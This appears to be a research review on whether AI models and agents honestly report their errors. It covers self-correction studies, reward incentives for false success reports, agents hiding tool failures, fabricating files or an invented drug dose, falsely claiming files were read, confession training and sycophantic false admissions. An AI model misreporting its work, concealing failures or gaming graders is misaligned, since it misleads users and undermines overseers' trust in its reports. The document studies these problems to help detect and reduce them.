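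| | DeepSeek-Chat | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Claude 3 Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved at the first attempt | 94.0% | 66.4% | 70.4% |
| Wrong solutions | 30 | 168 | 148 |
| Detected as wrong | 17 (57%) | 137 (82%) | 15 (10%) |
| Corrected when asked to check | 5 (17%) | 45 (27%) | 43 (29%) |
| Corrected with a hint about the faulty step | 8 (27%) | 26 (15%) | 19 (13%) |
| Corrected within three rounds | 6 (20%) | 114 (68%) | 90 (61%) |

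Claude corrected nearly three times as many errors as it detected. A model asked to check a solution can work through the problem again and reach a new answer without judging the first one wrong.

The chat-format explanation does not easily account for Claude's low detection rate. The detection prompt referred to "this solution" without saying whose it was, yet Claude still accepted nine in ten of its own wrong solutions. GPT-3.5 detected far more, but Li does not report how often the models called a correct solution wrong, so GPT-3.5 may have been more inclined to call any solution wrong.

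The hints came from the models' own guesses about where the error was. The hints made GPT-3.5 and Claude less successful at correcting errors, perhaps because a wrong guess pointed them to the wrong step. The paper states that hints hurt all three models, but DeepSeek corrected 8 errors with hints and 5 without.

Li notes that DeepSeek, the strongest model, corrected the smallest share of its errors, which seems paradoxical. The difference in single attempts is weak evidence because DeepSeek made only 30 errors, and three more corrections would have brought it level with GPT-3.5. But the difference after three rounds, 20% against more than 60%, is too large to dismiss as chance.

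Li's explanation is that stronger models make fewer but "deeper" errors, such as misreading the problem, while weaker ones make more slips in calculation. This could produce the paradox even if the models were equally good at correcting any given kind of error. Suppose two models each correct 40% of their easy errors and 10% of their hard ones:

| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Easy errors | 30, of which 12 corrected | 5, of which 2 corrected |
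| Hard errors | 10, of which 1 corrected | 10, of which 1 corrected |
| Total corrected | 13 of 40 (33%) | 3 of 15 (20%) |

The stronger model looks worse only because it made so few easy errors to begin with.

Li's evidence for this explanation is mixed. GPT-3.5 classed 62% of its errors as calculation slips, compared with 22% for DeepSeek. But Claude classed only 37% that way and still had the highest correction rate in a single attempt. The labels may also be unreliable, because the models labelled their own errors and a model that misunderstood a problem may not be able to tell that it did.

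Tsui ran a better test by giving every model the same errors. On school maths problems where the error was in the model's own turn, Llama 3.3 70B reached the right answer in 27.5% of cases, compared with 1.9% for the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. Qwen2.5 72B did so in 58.0% of cases, compared with 19.0% for Qwen2.5 7B. These results are evidence against the idea that stronger models are inherently worse at correcting themselves, and are consistent with the view that the errors remaining in a strong model's first attempt are harder to correct.

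Larger models do not always correct themselves better, however. With reasoning off, the largest Qwen3 model that Tsui tested reached the right answer in only 7.3% of cases, slightly less often than a Qwen3 model about one seventeenth its size. With reasoning on, both averaged more than 84% across the three sets of questions, so for these two models reasoning mattered far more than size.

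## The case that training teaches models to report success

An AI agent may also leave a failure out of its report because its training rewarded reports of success. Developers train agents partly through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks, a grader (a person, a program or another model) scores each attempt, and the model is adjusted to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. That behaviour includes the report at the end, so if graders give high scores to work that looks finished, the model may learn to describe its work as finished even when its own record shows otherwise.

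Training could teach a model to report success without making it lenient when it rates its own work. The model could give its failed patch a low score when asked for a rating, but still leave the failure out of its report on the job.

### What a false report earns

Suppose an agent has failed at a task. A report that makes the work look successful scores 1, an admission of failure scores 0.3, and a false report that the grader detects scores −1. If graders detect 20% of false reports, a false report earns on average

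0.80 × 1 + 0.20 × (−1) = 0.6

which is twice what the agent would earn by admitting the failure. If graders detect a share d of false reports, the average is 1 − 2d. This equals 0.3 when d is 0.35, so graders must catch more than 35% of false reports before honesty scores better.

The comparison has the same form as the disclosure rule for people, but the agent doesn't have to calculate or fear anything. Over many thousands of attempts, training simply strengthens whichever kind of report has scored higher. Developers can shift the balance by changing the scores:

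| Scoring | Average for a false report at 20% detection | Score for admitting failure | Detection rate at which lying stops paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 0.6 | 0.3 | 35% |
| Admission earns more | 0.6 | 0.7 | 15% |
| Detected false report costs 3 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 17.5% |
| Admission earns nothing | 0.6 | 0 | 50% |

Raising the reward for an admitted failure to 0.7 shrinks the extra reward for finishing the task from 0.7 to 0.3, so training encourages good work less strongly.

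A high average detection rate may not be enough either. Suppose graders catch 75% of false claims about test results, because they can rerun the tests, but only 5% of false claims to have read a document. If the two kinds of false claim are equally common, graders catch 40% overall, which is above the threshold. But false claims about tests earn −0.5 on average, while false claims about reading earn 0.9. A model that can tell the two apart will learn to be honest about tests and dishonest about reading.

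The same scores can discourage an agent from looking for failures. When its work has failed, an agent that reports success without checking scores 0.6 on average, while one that checks, finds the failure and admits it scores 0.3. Unless checking often lets the agent fix the fault, training could therefore produce agents that don't notice their failures, as well as agents that notice them but leave them out of their reports.

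Smyth and colleagues point out that a model may make false reports even if training never rewarded them. If the training tasks were so easy that agents always did what they reported, a model that had learned only to claim completion would score the same as an honest one, and the difference would appear only on a long or tedious task. Better detection during training would then not help, because there would be no false reports to detect. Developers would have to add tasks that agents are likely to leave unfinished.

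### Agents that met a failure and did not mention it

Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, gave 200 tasks to agents running on 11 models. The agents could not complete the tasks as instructed because the researchers had broken or removed tools, or asked for files that did not exist. The tasks were ordinary requests to read or download a file and use its contents, in fields such as medicine, law and economics, and nothing in the instructions encouraged lying. GPT-5 then judged whether each agent's answer disclosed the problem.

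| Problem | Concealment the judge counted | Average | Lowest and highest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| File-reading tools broken | Answered without reporting the failure | 62.5% | GPT-4.1, 27.5%; Kimi K2, 97.5% |
| File did not contain the answer | Answered without saying so | 76.4% | Llama 3.1 405B, 55.0%; Kimi K2, 90.0% |
| File unreadable, but a similar one lay beside it | Used the other file without saying so | 53.6% | Llama 3.1 405B, 2.5%; GLM-4.5, 90.0% |
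| No download tool | Did not report the failed download | 72.0% | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 30.0%; two models, 97.5% |
| File to download did not exist | Did not report the failed download | 60.7% | GPT-5, 0%; DeepSeek V3.1 Terminus, 82.5% |

Some agents wrote the missing file themselves, saved it under the requested name and presented it as the download. They did this in 22% of the tasks with no download tool and 45% of those where the file did not exist. These rates are conservative, because an agent was counted as honest if its answer or the file contained any hint that the contents were synthetic.

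The agents could see most of these failures, because the broken tools returned error messages. In one log, a search for a drug's dose returned "Dose found: None", and the agent then chose a specific dose and added a plausible explanation. Guo and colleagues present ten such logs as representative. The logs show that agents sometimes omit a failure that is in their own record, but not how often they do so. The case is weakest for the files that lacked the answer, because the tools worked normally and a model might have misread the file and mistaken something in it for the answer.

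The researchers then changed the instructions for three models that had concealed a lot:

| Share of answers that concealed the problem | DeepSeek V3.1 Terminus | Kimi K2 | GLM-4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed answer format required | 87.5% | 95.0% | 87.5% |
| Format requirement removed | 47.5% | 72.5% | 52.5% |
| No instruction about honesty | 63.8% | 83.3% | 77.5% |
| Told not to guess and to report problems | 25.0% | 50.0% | 30.0% |

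If training rewarded agents for using the right format, that could explain why the format mattered so much. But an agent that must reply with one of four options also has no way to admit a problem. The effect of the honesty instruction is easier to interpret. These agents were able to report the problem in many of the cases where they otherwise would not have, as Zhu and colleagues also found with models that read a record of a failed tool.

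In the download tasks, the agents also had a second job to do with the file. Removing that job lowered concealment from 90% to 70% for DeepSeek and from 90% to 76% for Kimi, but hardly changed GLM's rate. An agent with only the download to report on can't fill its answer with the results of a later step.

Guo and colleagues suggest two causes. Training may have put more weight on answers that look helpful and complete than on answers that rest on evidence. Or the agent may treat an error message, which is just one line of text among many, as a minor glitch that it can work around. The second explanation could apply even if no grader had ever rewarded concealment, because it concerns whether the agent treats a failure as something to report. The experiments don't distinguish between the two causes.

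### Unread files and unfinished code

The models in those tests date from 2025 or earlier and faced impossible tasks. Smyth and colleagues tested newer models on file reviews that the agents could have completed. When agents left files unread, between 59% (Claude Opus 5) and 96% (GPT-5.6-luna) of their reviews misled the user, either by claiming full coverage or by not mentioning the gap.

Models differed in how they misled. Opus 5 admitted the gap in 25 of its 61 incomplete reviews and falsely claimed to have read everything in the other 36. Grok 4.6 made a false claim in only 8 of its 82 incomplete reviews but didn't mention the gap in 54. A test that counted only false claims would rank Grok as the most honest of the 12 models, with a rate of 10%. Counting omissions as well raises its rate to 76%.

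Agents that had read less than a tenth of the material claimed a complete review about as often as agents that had read nearly all of it. If the false claims had come mainly from agents that missed a file or two near the end, a natural explanation would be that they had lost track of which files they had opened. That explanation is hard to apply to agents that had read so little.

Some agents delegate part of a job to subagents, which are further copies of a model that report back to the main agent. The main agent may then repeat a subagent's false claim by mistake. The researchers tested this in 1,200 additional runs, requiring delegation in half of them and forbidding it in the rest. Agents covered more files when they delegated. Among the reviews that were still incomplete, Claude models misled the user more often when they had to delegate, so unreliable subagents may account for some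 of their false reports. The GPT models misled the user at a rate at or near 100% either way, so subagents can't explain their false reports.

Stronger models within each family were no more candid about their incomplete reviews than weaker ones. If agents gave false accounts because they lacked the skill to compare their records with a list of files, stronger models should have done better. The result is easier to explain as a learned habit of reporting completion, though it doesn't show where the habit came from. Smyth and colleagues designed the reviews to be long and demanding because agents did not reliably give false accounts of simpler ones, so the rates don't apply to agents' work in general.

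In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) took a random sample of 435 reports that coding agents had written for developers during everyday work, and checked each claim against the record of the agent's work. In 162 reports (37%), the record contradicted or did not support at least one claim, and 100 of these reports contained two or more such claims.

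Much of this looks like failure to check rather than concealment. In a separate set, Yang and colleagues classified 339 claims that agents admitted were wrong after a developer challenged them. About 69% overstated what the work had achieved. One agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result to the wrong place and reported "Done". It found and fixed the mistake only after the developer questioned the report and a second upload did not help, which suggests that it had not known. Another agent reported that a new version of a service was running and healthy, based on a health check of the old version.

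By contrast, 13 of the 339 claims misstated what the agent had done and 21 misreported the outcome of a check. These 34 claims, 10% of the total, are the most likely to involve an agent omitting or altering what its own record plainly showed, though some may be honest mistakes. But the 339 claims are only those that developers noticed. A developer who tries a broken feature will discover the fault, but using the feature won't reveal that the agent never opened a file it claimed to have read. Concealment could therefore account for more than 10% of the false claims that nobody challenged.

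Even if agents often report success without checking their work, training that rewards apparent success may still be the cause. Under the scores in the worked example, an agent gains nothing by finding a failure that it can't repair. Yang and colleagues' records can't confirm this explanation, because an agent that never learned to check its work would produce the same records.

### Whether rewards are the cause

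None of these three studies compared a model before and after reinforcement learning, so they cannot show that rewards caused the false reports. Smyth and colleagues say that they did not test this.

Smyth and colleagues offer some more direct evidence. They report that OpenAI attributed its o3 model's false claims about its own actions to graders that had rewarded attempts that looked successful. OpenAI can inspect o3's training and outsiders cannot, so its account is well informed but hard to verify. Smyth and colleagues also cite Wen and colleagues (2025), who found that training on human feedback made models better at convincing the people who judged them without an equal gain in correctness.

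Yang and colleagues describe two cases in which training against a model judge taught models to give empty assurances. Qwen-AgentWorld, a model that predicts what an agent's tools will return, began to insert statements that things had succeeded, which raised its scores without making its predictions more accurate. An assistant called SALMON learned to add remarks saying that its answers were helpful or perfect, so its developers added a rule against judging its own performance. In both cases the model earned extra reward by praising its work, though neither was an agent reporting on a job it had done.

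How much reward a false report gets depends heavily on the judge, and not every judge is fooled. Yang and colleagues cite a test in which fixed, persuasive answers containing nothing about the task beat GPT-4's real answers less than 1% of the time, although answers built to exploit the judge's format did much better.

The reward explanation also predicts more false reports on harder tasks, where success is more difficult to achieve but just as easy to claim. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that cheating was concentrated in its hardest tasks. However, cheating includes more than false reporting, and hard tasks also give a model more opportunities for honest mistakes.

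A better test would be to change the rewards and see whether the reports change, and OpenAI has done something similar. According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI trained models on impossible tasks, rewarded them for admitting failure, and reported that they made fewer false claims as a result. Guo and colleagues think such measures explain GPT-5's good results on some of their tasks. When the file it was asked to download did not exist, GPT-5 reported the problem every time. But it failed to mention the problem in 72.5% of tasks where it had no download tool and 62.5% of those where it could not open the file.

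Smyth and colleagues tested three GPT-5.6 models, released after this change in training, on reviews that were possible but tedious. When the models left a review incomplete, they misled the user 94% of the time. Rewarding admissions may therefore have taught them to recognise and report impossible tasks, but not to admit when they had left possible work unfinished. They might have misled users even more often without the training, but nobody outside OpenAI can compare them with versions trained without it.

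### What the developers measure

Developers have begun to measure whether their models overstate their work. Smyth and colleagues note that Anthropic scores the Claude 5 models on "false completion claims" in its system cards (the reports it publishes alongside new models), and that it acknowledges that Opus 5 can pass on subagents' claims without verifying them. In its card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI lists overclaiming success among the misaligned behaviours it found in coding work.

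OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes a simulation using more than 54,000 of the company's internal coding tasks, in which the newer GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for higher-severity misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6-sol. The overview does not break the flags down by behaviour or give a separate figure for honest reporting, so overstated reports could have fallen by much more than half, or not at all.

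These are OpenAI's measurements of its own product. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) adds that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings. It also lists evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, as a limit on what the alignment results show. An agent that reports more carefully when it recognises a test would look more honest in the developer's figures than it is with users.

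### Graders that read the record

The reward a model can expect for a false report depends on how often the grader catches such reports, and a grader that sees only the report has little evidence to check it against. Yang and colleagues built a detector from GPT-6 Astra that receives the report together with the full record of the agent's work. It checks each claim in the report for the kinds of discrepancy the researchers had found in their earlier cases. For comparison, they gave Astra the same material and asked only whether it could find any unfaithful claims.

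| | Plain request | Detector |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful claims caught | 59.7% | 87.0% |
| Faithful claims wrongly flagged | 4.2% | 2.2% |
| Average score for a false report in the worked example | −0.19 | −0.74 |

Even the plain request produces a rate well above the 35% that the worked example requires. On these figures, false reports persist in training because graders compare reports with records too rarely or not at all, not because the comparison is too difficult.

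Wrong flags would penalize honest agents. The reports in this test contained almost six claims each on average. If the detector's mistakes were independent of one another, it would wrongly flag at least one claim in about 12% of fully accurate reports, and the plain request would do so in about 22%. With a penalty of 1 for any flag, an accurate report of a real success would earn 0.76 on average under the detector instead of 1. An agent could avoid the penalty by making fewer claims, which would leave developers with less informative reports.

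The agents whose reports the detector checked had also never been trained against it. Training rewards whatever gets past the grader, so the detector's success rate could fall if agents were trained against it. The detector can also only compare a report with the record. If an agent claims that a feature works under a condition it never tested, the detector can flag the claim as unsupported but can't determine whether the feature works.

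### Training a model to admit its mistakes

Developers could also train models to admit their errors. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2026) did this with GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, using 770 very short dialogues. They wrote 385 school-level factual questions and used each in two dialogues. In one, the assistant answers correctly and confirms the answer when the user asks whether it was true. In the other, the assistant answers wrongly and admits it when asked. The researchers trained the model on both of the assistant's replies in each dialogue, so it learned to make some mistakes as well as to admit them.

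They then tested the model on four long and quite different tasks. The instructions gave it a secret objective alongside the user's request and told it not to reveal the secret. While organising travel, for example, it had to book only American Airlines flights even though they were much more expensive. Afterwards, the researchers asked the model whether it had hidden goals and scored its answers with F1, which ranges from 0 to 1 and combines the share of secret objectives the model admitted with the share of its admissions that were true.

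Before training, GPT-4.1 always denied having a secret objective and scored 0. After training, it scored 0.98 on the most direct question and almost never confessed to an objective it did not have. Under further questioning, it revealed between 28% and 100% of the objective's details, depending on the task, compared with none before. It also became more honest, though to a lesser extent, about whether it was being transparent or following its developer's rules. Its honesty improved least on whether it was doing anything harmful, partly because some secret objectives were not clearly harmful.

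Honesty carried over from school quizzes to a very different task, but the test did not cover reports of work. The researchers had put the objective in the model's instructions, and the trained model admitted to having it whether or not it had carried it out. A model could learn to repeat its instructions and still claim to have read files it never opened.

The training worked much less well when the mistakes were not the model's own. In one variant, the dialogues supplied the wrong answers and the model trained only on the admissions. It then detected far fewer secret objectives in two of the four tasks and revealed no details of the objectives in any task. The effect partly returned when the model was told to give a wrong answer, so that the supplied mistake was one it might have produced.

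Another variant used very hard questions that GPT-4.1 got wrong in all ten attempts, usually with the same wrong answer. Most of the carry-over disappeared when the researchers trained the model to call that answer false, which was correct, but much of it returned when they instead trained the model to call the answer true, as it apparently believed. The training seems to make a model more willing to state what it already believes. It would not help with errors the model hasn't noticed, and trying to teach the model to admit those errors could undo the benefit.

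The researchers also trained a model to give the wrong answers without any admissions. Its accuracy in saying whether its answers had been true fell from 99% to 72%, where guessing would give 50%. Training it to give false answers therefore made its account of them less reliable, even though no dialogue had taught it to deny a mistake. This somewhat supports the idea that rewarding false reports would affect more than the reports themselves, although the model was trained by imitating examples, not through rewards.

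The full method had drawbacks. When a user's instruction conflicted with one from the developer, GPT-4.1 followed the developer's in 72% of cases before the training and 61% after it. After training, the model also tended to give short answers without working through the problem, which lowered its scores on hard science and maths questions until the researchers told it to reason step by step. The model remained just as likely to pursue the secret objective, so the training changed only what it said afterwards.

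The drop in obedience complicates the main result because the order to keep the secret was a developer's instruction. A model that follows developers' instructions less often will reveal more secrets without being more honest. Li and colleagues acknowledge this and think it unlikely to be the main cause of the result, but they recommend testing confessions that do not require the model to disobey.

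They also left the working model unchanged and questioned a trained copy about the record of the original's work. This avoids the drawbacks of training the working model, since the copy never does the job. The copy still detected and described secret objectives much better than the untrained model did. But when the instructions also supplied an innocent cover story, the copy identified the secret objective less reliably than a trained model that had done the work itself.

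## The objection that models admit mistakes they did not make

When a user objects to a correct answer, a model will sometimes apologise for a mistake it did not make and give a wrong answer instead. This appears to count against the idea that models under-report their errors, because a model that does this does not seem to be hiding errors or favouring its own work.

### Early tests with "Are you sure?"

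Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with users at the expense of accuracy. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) gives an example in which GPT-4 correctly named China as the largest producer of rice in 2020. The user replied, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" The model apologised and named India. Claude 1.3, another model in the study, wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.

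In *Are You Sure?*, Laban and colleagues (2023) tested five ways of challenging a model's answers. Some simply expressed doubt, while in others the user cited a teacher or claimed a doctorate in linguistics. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Gupta, Jindal and colleagues, 2026) reports that the ten models Laban and colleagues tested changed 46% of their answers on average. Some changes were improvements, but overall accuracy fell.

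Models can change right answers to wrong ones even when no user objects. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, had models review their own answers without outside feedback. Accuracy sometimes fell, which means the models had changed more answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right. *MatSciBench* (2025) found the same with materials science questions and five newer models that did not reason at length. Self-review made 342 answers worse and 233 better. Accuracy fell most on easy questions, where more of the models' original answers were right.

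### How models from 2025 and 2026 respond

*Certainty robustness* (Saadat and Nemzer, 2026) tested four models on 200 maths and reasoning questions. It challenged each answer in two ways, using a separate copy of the conversation for each challenge.

| Model | Right at first | "Are you sure?": right answers lost | "Are you sure?": wrong answers corrected | "You are wrong!": right answers lost | "You are wrong!": wrong answers corrected |
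|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 169 | 2 (1%) | 7 (23%) | 14 (8%) | 11 (35%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 131 | 9 (7%) | 10 (14%) | 93 (71%) | 11 (16%) |
| GPT-5.2 | 133 | 72 (54%) | 6 (9%) | 30 (23%) | 11 (16%) |
| Llama 4 Scout | 73 | 6 (8%) | 12 (9%) | 14 (19%) | 18 (14%) |

Claude kept most of its right answers when the user expressed doubt but abandoned 71% of them when the user flatly contradicted it. GPT-5.2 abandoned more right answers after mild doubt than after contradiction. A general eagerness to please would not produce that pattern. Gemini came closest to what a user would want, since it was much more likely to correct a wrong answer than to abandon a right one.

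Saadat and Nemzer also score each model on each challenge, but the score does not show how many right answers the model lost or how many wrong ones it corrected. A right answer that becomes wrong and a wrong answer that becomes right each earn one point, so the score is the average of the model's accuracy before and after the challenge.

The GPT-5.2 result may not be typical. *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) challenged models over eight rounds and found that GPT-5.2 rarely abandoned right answers. The two studies may differ in how much the model reasoned before answering again, which can have a large effect. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, challenged Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and varied the maximum length of its reply. Raising the limit from 96 tokens (words or parts of words) to 1,024 increased the share of wrong answers it corrected from 12.3%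 to 43.2%, and the share of right answers it abandoned from 8.4% to 13.6%. Tests that cut replies short can therefore make a model look worse at correcting itself than it is.

A model may also change its answer simply because its answers vary. To allow for this, Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, replayed each conversation with and without the user's objection and counted only the difference. They tested 11 models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, most of them with extended reasoning switched off or kept to a minimum.

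Two Claude models responded in opposite ways when users challenged their answers to arithmetic problems. Sonnet 4.6 gave up wrong answers more often than right ones, by 51 percentage points when the user stated an opposing opinion and by 65 when the user mildly questioned the answer. It often reworked the problem when challenged. Its replies contained visible calculations 15% of the time without a challenge, compared with 70% to 91% under four of the six civil challenges, and most of those replies ended with the right answer. Haiku 4.5 gave up right answers more often than wrong ones when the user stated an opposing opinion, by 16.5 points, and usually showed no new calculation.

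The objection therefore describes some current models better than others. It fits Haiku 4.5, but Sonnet 4.6's changes on these problems were mostly corrections.

### Why a model can be both stubborn and easily swayed

A model that gives up right answers under pressure can still be too confident when nobody objects. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, found both tendencies in the same models.

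They asked mainly about the latitude of cities, with two options, such as whether Ban Pa Sak lies at 16.8 or 25.3 degrees. After the model chose, a second message invited it to make a final choice. The researchers varied three things:

- whether the model could see its first answer or found "xx" in its place
- whether advice from another model agreed with that answer, opposed it or was missing
- how accurate the adviser supposedly was, from 50% to 100% in steps of ten

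The researchers invented the adviser, so they could set its opinion and accuracy freely. They tested Gemma 3 12B, a Google model, on 2,000 questions in each of the 36 combinations. To measure the model's confidence, they took the probability it assigned to each option and adjusted these probabilities to match how often it was right.

| Advice | Changed its answer, first answer hidden | Changed its answer, first answer visible |
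|---|---|---|
| Opposed | 85.0% | 39.2% |
| Missing | Some changes | 0% |
| Agreed | Almost none | 0% |

Seeing its first answer raised the model's confidence in that answer by about 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1, although the answer contained no new information. Simple copying does not explain this. In another experiment, the model had to say which of two numbers was even, and the researchers sometimes replaced its right answer with the wrong one. The model changed the planted answer 74.5% of the time and its own answer 8.8% of the time.

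The effect also depended on who the model was told had written the answer. When the researchers attributed the visible answer to a different model, Gemma changed it about as often as when the answer was hidden. Stated authorship mattered much less when models rated their own patches in a fresh context, so its influence seems to depend on the task.

Gemma also gave opposing advice too much weight. Kumaran and colleagues compared its confidence with that of an ideal reasoner who uses Bayes' rule to combine the initial confidence with the adviser's stated accuracy. When Gemma could not see its first answer, opposing advice moved its confidence 2.58 times as far as it should have, and supporting advice moved it 1.1 times as far. When it could see the answer, opposing advice still moved its confidence twice as far as it should have, after the researchers subtracted the boost from seeing the answer.

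Suppose the model is 80% confident in option b and an adviser who is right 70% of the time chooses a. Its confidence in b should become

(0.80 × 0.30) ÷ (0.80 × 0.30 + 0.20 × 0.70) = 0.63

which is a fall of 0.17, so the model should still choose b. Applying the study's averages to this case gives:

| | Confidence in b | Final choice |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal reasoner | 0.63 | b |
| First answer hidden: 0.80 − 2.58 × 0.17 | 0.37 | a |
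| First answer visible: 0.80 − 2 × 0.17 + 0.21 | 0.67 | b |

The two biases nearly cancel out when the model sees both its own answer and one opposing opinion. Without an opposing opinion, only the confidence boost from seeing its answer remains, so the model is overconfident. If the opposition is strong enough, the model abandons its answer even when it can see it.

An agent reporting on a finished job can see its earlier work, and usually nobody has told it that something is wrong. But a user who says "You are wrong!" is contradicting the model's answer. The same model could therefore leave real errors out of its report and later apologise for work that was correct, which helps to answer the objection.

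GPT-4o and o1-preview, two OpenAI models, were also more likely to keep an answer when they could see it. But all of these models are now old, and they had to choose between fixed options. The advice was presented as coming from another model rather than a user, and the study did not ask the models to report errors.

Huang and Zhang provide some newer evidence that models can be less likely to abandon an answer when the work behind it is visible. They placed full calculations in Sonnet 4.6's earlier turn. When the calculation was correct, objections made the model abandon the answer only 4 to 6 percentage points more often, compared with 17 to 32 points when it saw just the result. A calculation with one error also made the model more likely to keep the wrong answer when the user questioned it. However, the benefit for correct calculations was no longer clear on a new set of problems.

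### More admissions can mean worse reporting

A challenge can bring out more real errors and still make a model's admissions less useful. Suppose a model has given 100 answers, 20 of them wrong, and a user asks about each one, either neutrally or with an accusation:

| | Neutral request | Accusation |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers admitted, out of 20 | 6 | 14 |
| Right answers called wrong, out of 80 | 4 | 42 |
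| Total admissions | 10 | 56 |
| Share of admissions that are true | 60% | 25% |

The accusation more than doubles the number of true admissions, but it increases false admissions tenfold. Since 20% of the answers are wrong, about 20% of admissions would be true if the model flagged answers at random. After the accusation, the share of admissions that are true is only slightly higher than that.

Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, found a similar problem when he gave Qwen2.5-7B, another small model, the option to abstain. The model abstained on 94% of the questions it had answered wrongly twice, but also on 62% of those it had answered correctly. At those rates, it would withdraw about 19 of the 20 wrong answers above and 50 of the 80 right ones.

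Whether a challenge improves accuracy also depends on how many answers were right to begin with. Lee gives a simple rule. If *a* is the share of answers that were right, *c* the share of wrong answers that the model corrects and *k* the share of right answers that it abandons, then

change in accuracy = (1 − *a*) × *c* − *a* × *k*

A challenge therefore helps only if *a* is below *c* ÷ (*c* + *k*). For Qwen3-4B with long replies, the break-even point is 0.432 ÷ (0.432 + 0.136), or 76%. The model had answered 66% of the questions correctly, and the challenge raised its accuracy by 5.7 points. In the example with 80 right answers, a challenge with the same rates would correct about 9 answers and spoil 11.

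*No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) found that challenging two other small models turned 42% and 43% of their right answers wrong and corrected 12.5% and 14% of their wrong ones. By Lee's rule, challenging them would improve accuracy only if fewer than about a quarter of their original answers were right.

However, changed answers are an imperfect measure of admissions. A model that replaces one wrong answer with another has correctly admitted an error, but these studies do not count that as a correction. A model can also apologise without changing its answer. In Lee's tests, OLMo-2 7B abandoned 19.7% of its right answers, but opened 80% of its replies with a concession such as "You're right". When the original answer was right, anyone who reads that opening as an admission is misled, even if the final answer is still correct.

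### False confessions in people

People also admit errors they did not make. Kassin and Kiechel (1996), in *The social psychology of false confessions*, gave participants a typing task on a computer with one forbidden key, ALT. An experimenter then falsely accused each participant of pressing it and losing the study's data. The researchers varied two conditions:

| | Less pressure to confess | More pressure to confess |
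|---|---|---|
| Typing speed | 43 letters a minute | 67 letters a minute |
| Another student, secretly working with the researchers | Claimed not to have seen what happened | Claimed to have seen the participant press the key |

The experimenter then asked the participants to sign a confession that they had pressed the key by accident. Russano et al. (2005) describe this as the first laboratory method for producing false confessions.

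Many researchers have since run similar experiments. *The prevalence of false confessions in experimental laboratory simulations*, which combines their results, found that typing tasks produced more false confessions than experiments in which researchers accused people of cheating. False evidence made confessions more likely, but typing speed made no difference. People confessed less often when the forbidden key was in a spot where they were unlikely to hit it by accident.

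The position of the key suggests that some of these people were unsure what they had done. Someone typing quickly could brush a nearby key without noticing, whereas most people know whether they have cheated. Uncertainty also makes models easier to sway. When Huang and Zhang asked models for moral judgements, the effect of objections was 37 to 40 percentage points larger on questions a model had answered inconsistently than on questions it had always answered the same way. But some models also changed answers that had never varied. On those questions, Claude Sonnet 5 reversed 17.5% more of its verdicts after an opposing opinion than in a replay without the opinion.

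People may also confess to something they do not believe they did. Psychologists call this compliance, as distinct from internalisation, in which people come to believe the accusation. *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (2026) describes a pattern in reasoning models that looks like compliance. After repeated objections, a model's written reasoning still reached the right answer, but it gave the user a wrong one. This was the most common kind of failure in models that reasoned well. The written reasoning may not include everything that influenced the answer, so the similarity does not show that the model concealed a belief.

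False confessions do not show that people report all their real mistakes. The hospital staff in the earlier studies had to come forward without being accused, while the participants in Kassin and Kiechel's typing experiment faced an accusation and sometimes a witness. Those participants were all innocent, so the experiment could not show whether the same pressure would have produced more true confessions. Tests that challenge only a model's right answers likewise cannot show whether a challenge would lead it to admit more of its real mistakes.

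### How the wording of a request changes the result

A challenge that suggests a different answer tests more than willingness to admit an error. Gupta and colleagues examined SycEval, a test in which some objections name another answer and others only say that the model is wrong. Across three small models, naming an answer raised the share of replies that agreed with the user by 14 to 50 percentage points. A model that accepts the user's answer may be treating it as new information about the question, which "Are you sure?" does not provide.

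Models can also rank very differently under these two kinds of challenge. On Huang and Zhang's moral questions, ten models' rankings by how far opposing opinions swayed them were almost unrelated to their rankings under simple challenges (average correlation −0.01). GPT-5-mini changed its verdicts 38 percentage points more often when the user confidently stated the opposite view, but only 5 points more often when the user expressed mild doubt. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the figures were 3 and 15. A developer who wanted the model least likely to make false admissions could therefore pick either one, depending on which challenge they tested.

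It is less clear whether harsher wording produces more admissions. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) used 11 challenges, from "Are you sure?" to "That's wrong! Correct yourself immediately", and found that more aggressive challenges led to more agreement. But insults swayed Huang and Zhang's models less than civil challenges did. An insult may assert less clearly that the answer is wrong, so studies need to test rudeness and contradiction separately.

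A sympathetic question can also influence the answer. Russano et al. describe interrogators who play down an offence and offer face-saving excuses. They cite research in which people most often took such remarks to imply a lighter sentence. By the disclosure rule, the prospect of a lighter sentence should encourage guilty people to confess, but it also gives innocent people less to fear from a false confession.

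Neutral wording does not tell the model which answer the user expects. *Large Language Models have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability* (2024) found that unbiased prompts helped models correct themselves, though it tested only four models, all now old. A neutral question can still be too broad. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) asked models whether they had made "any factually inaccurate statements" or omitted key facts in their last response. A yes could refer to a false statement, an omission or both, and the model may be wrong about which part of its response was at fault.

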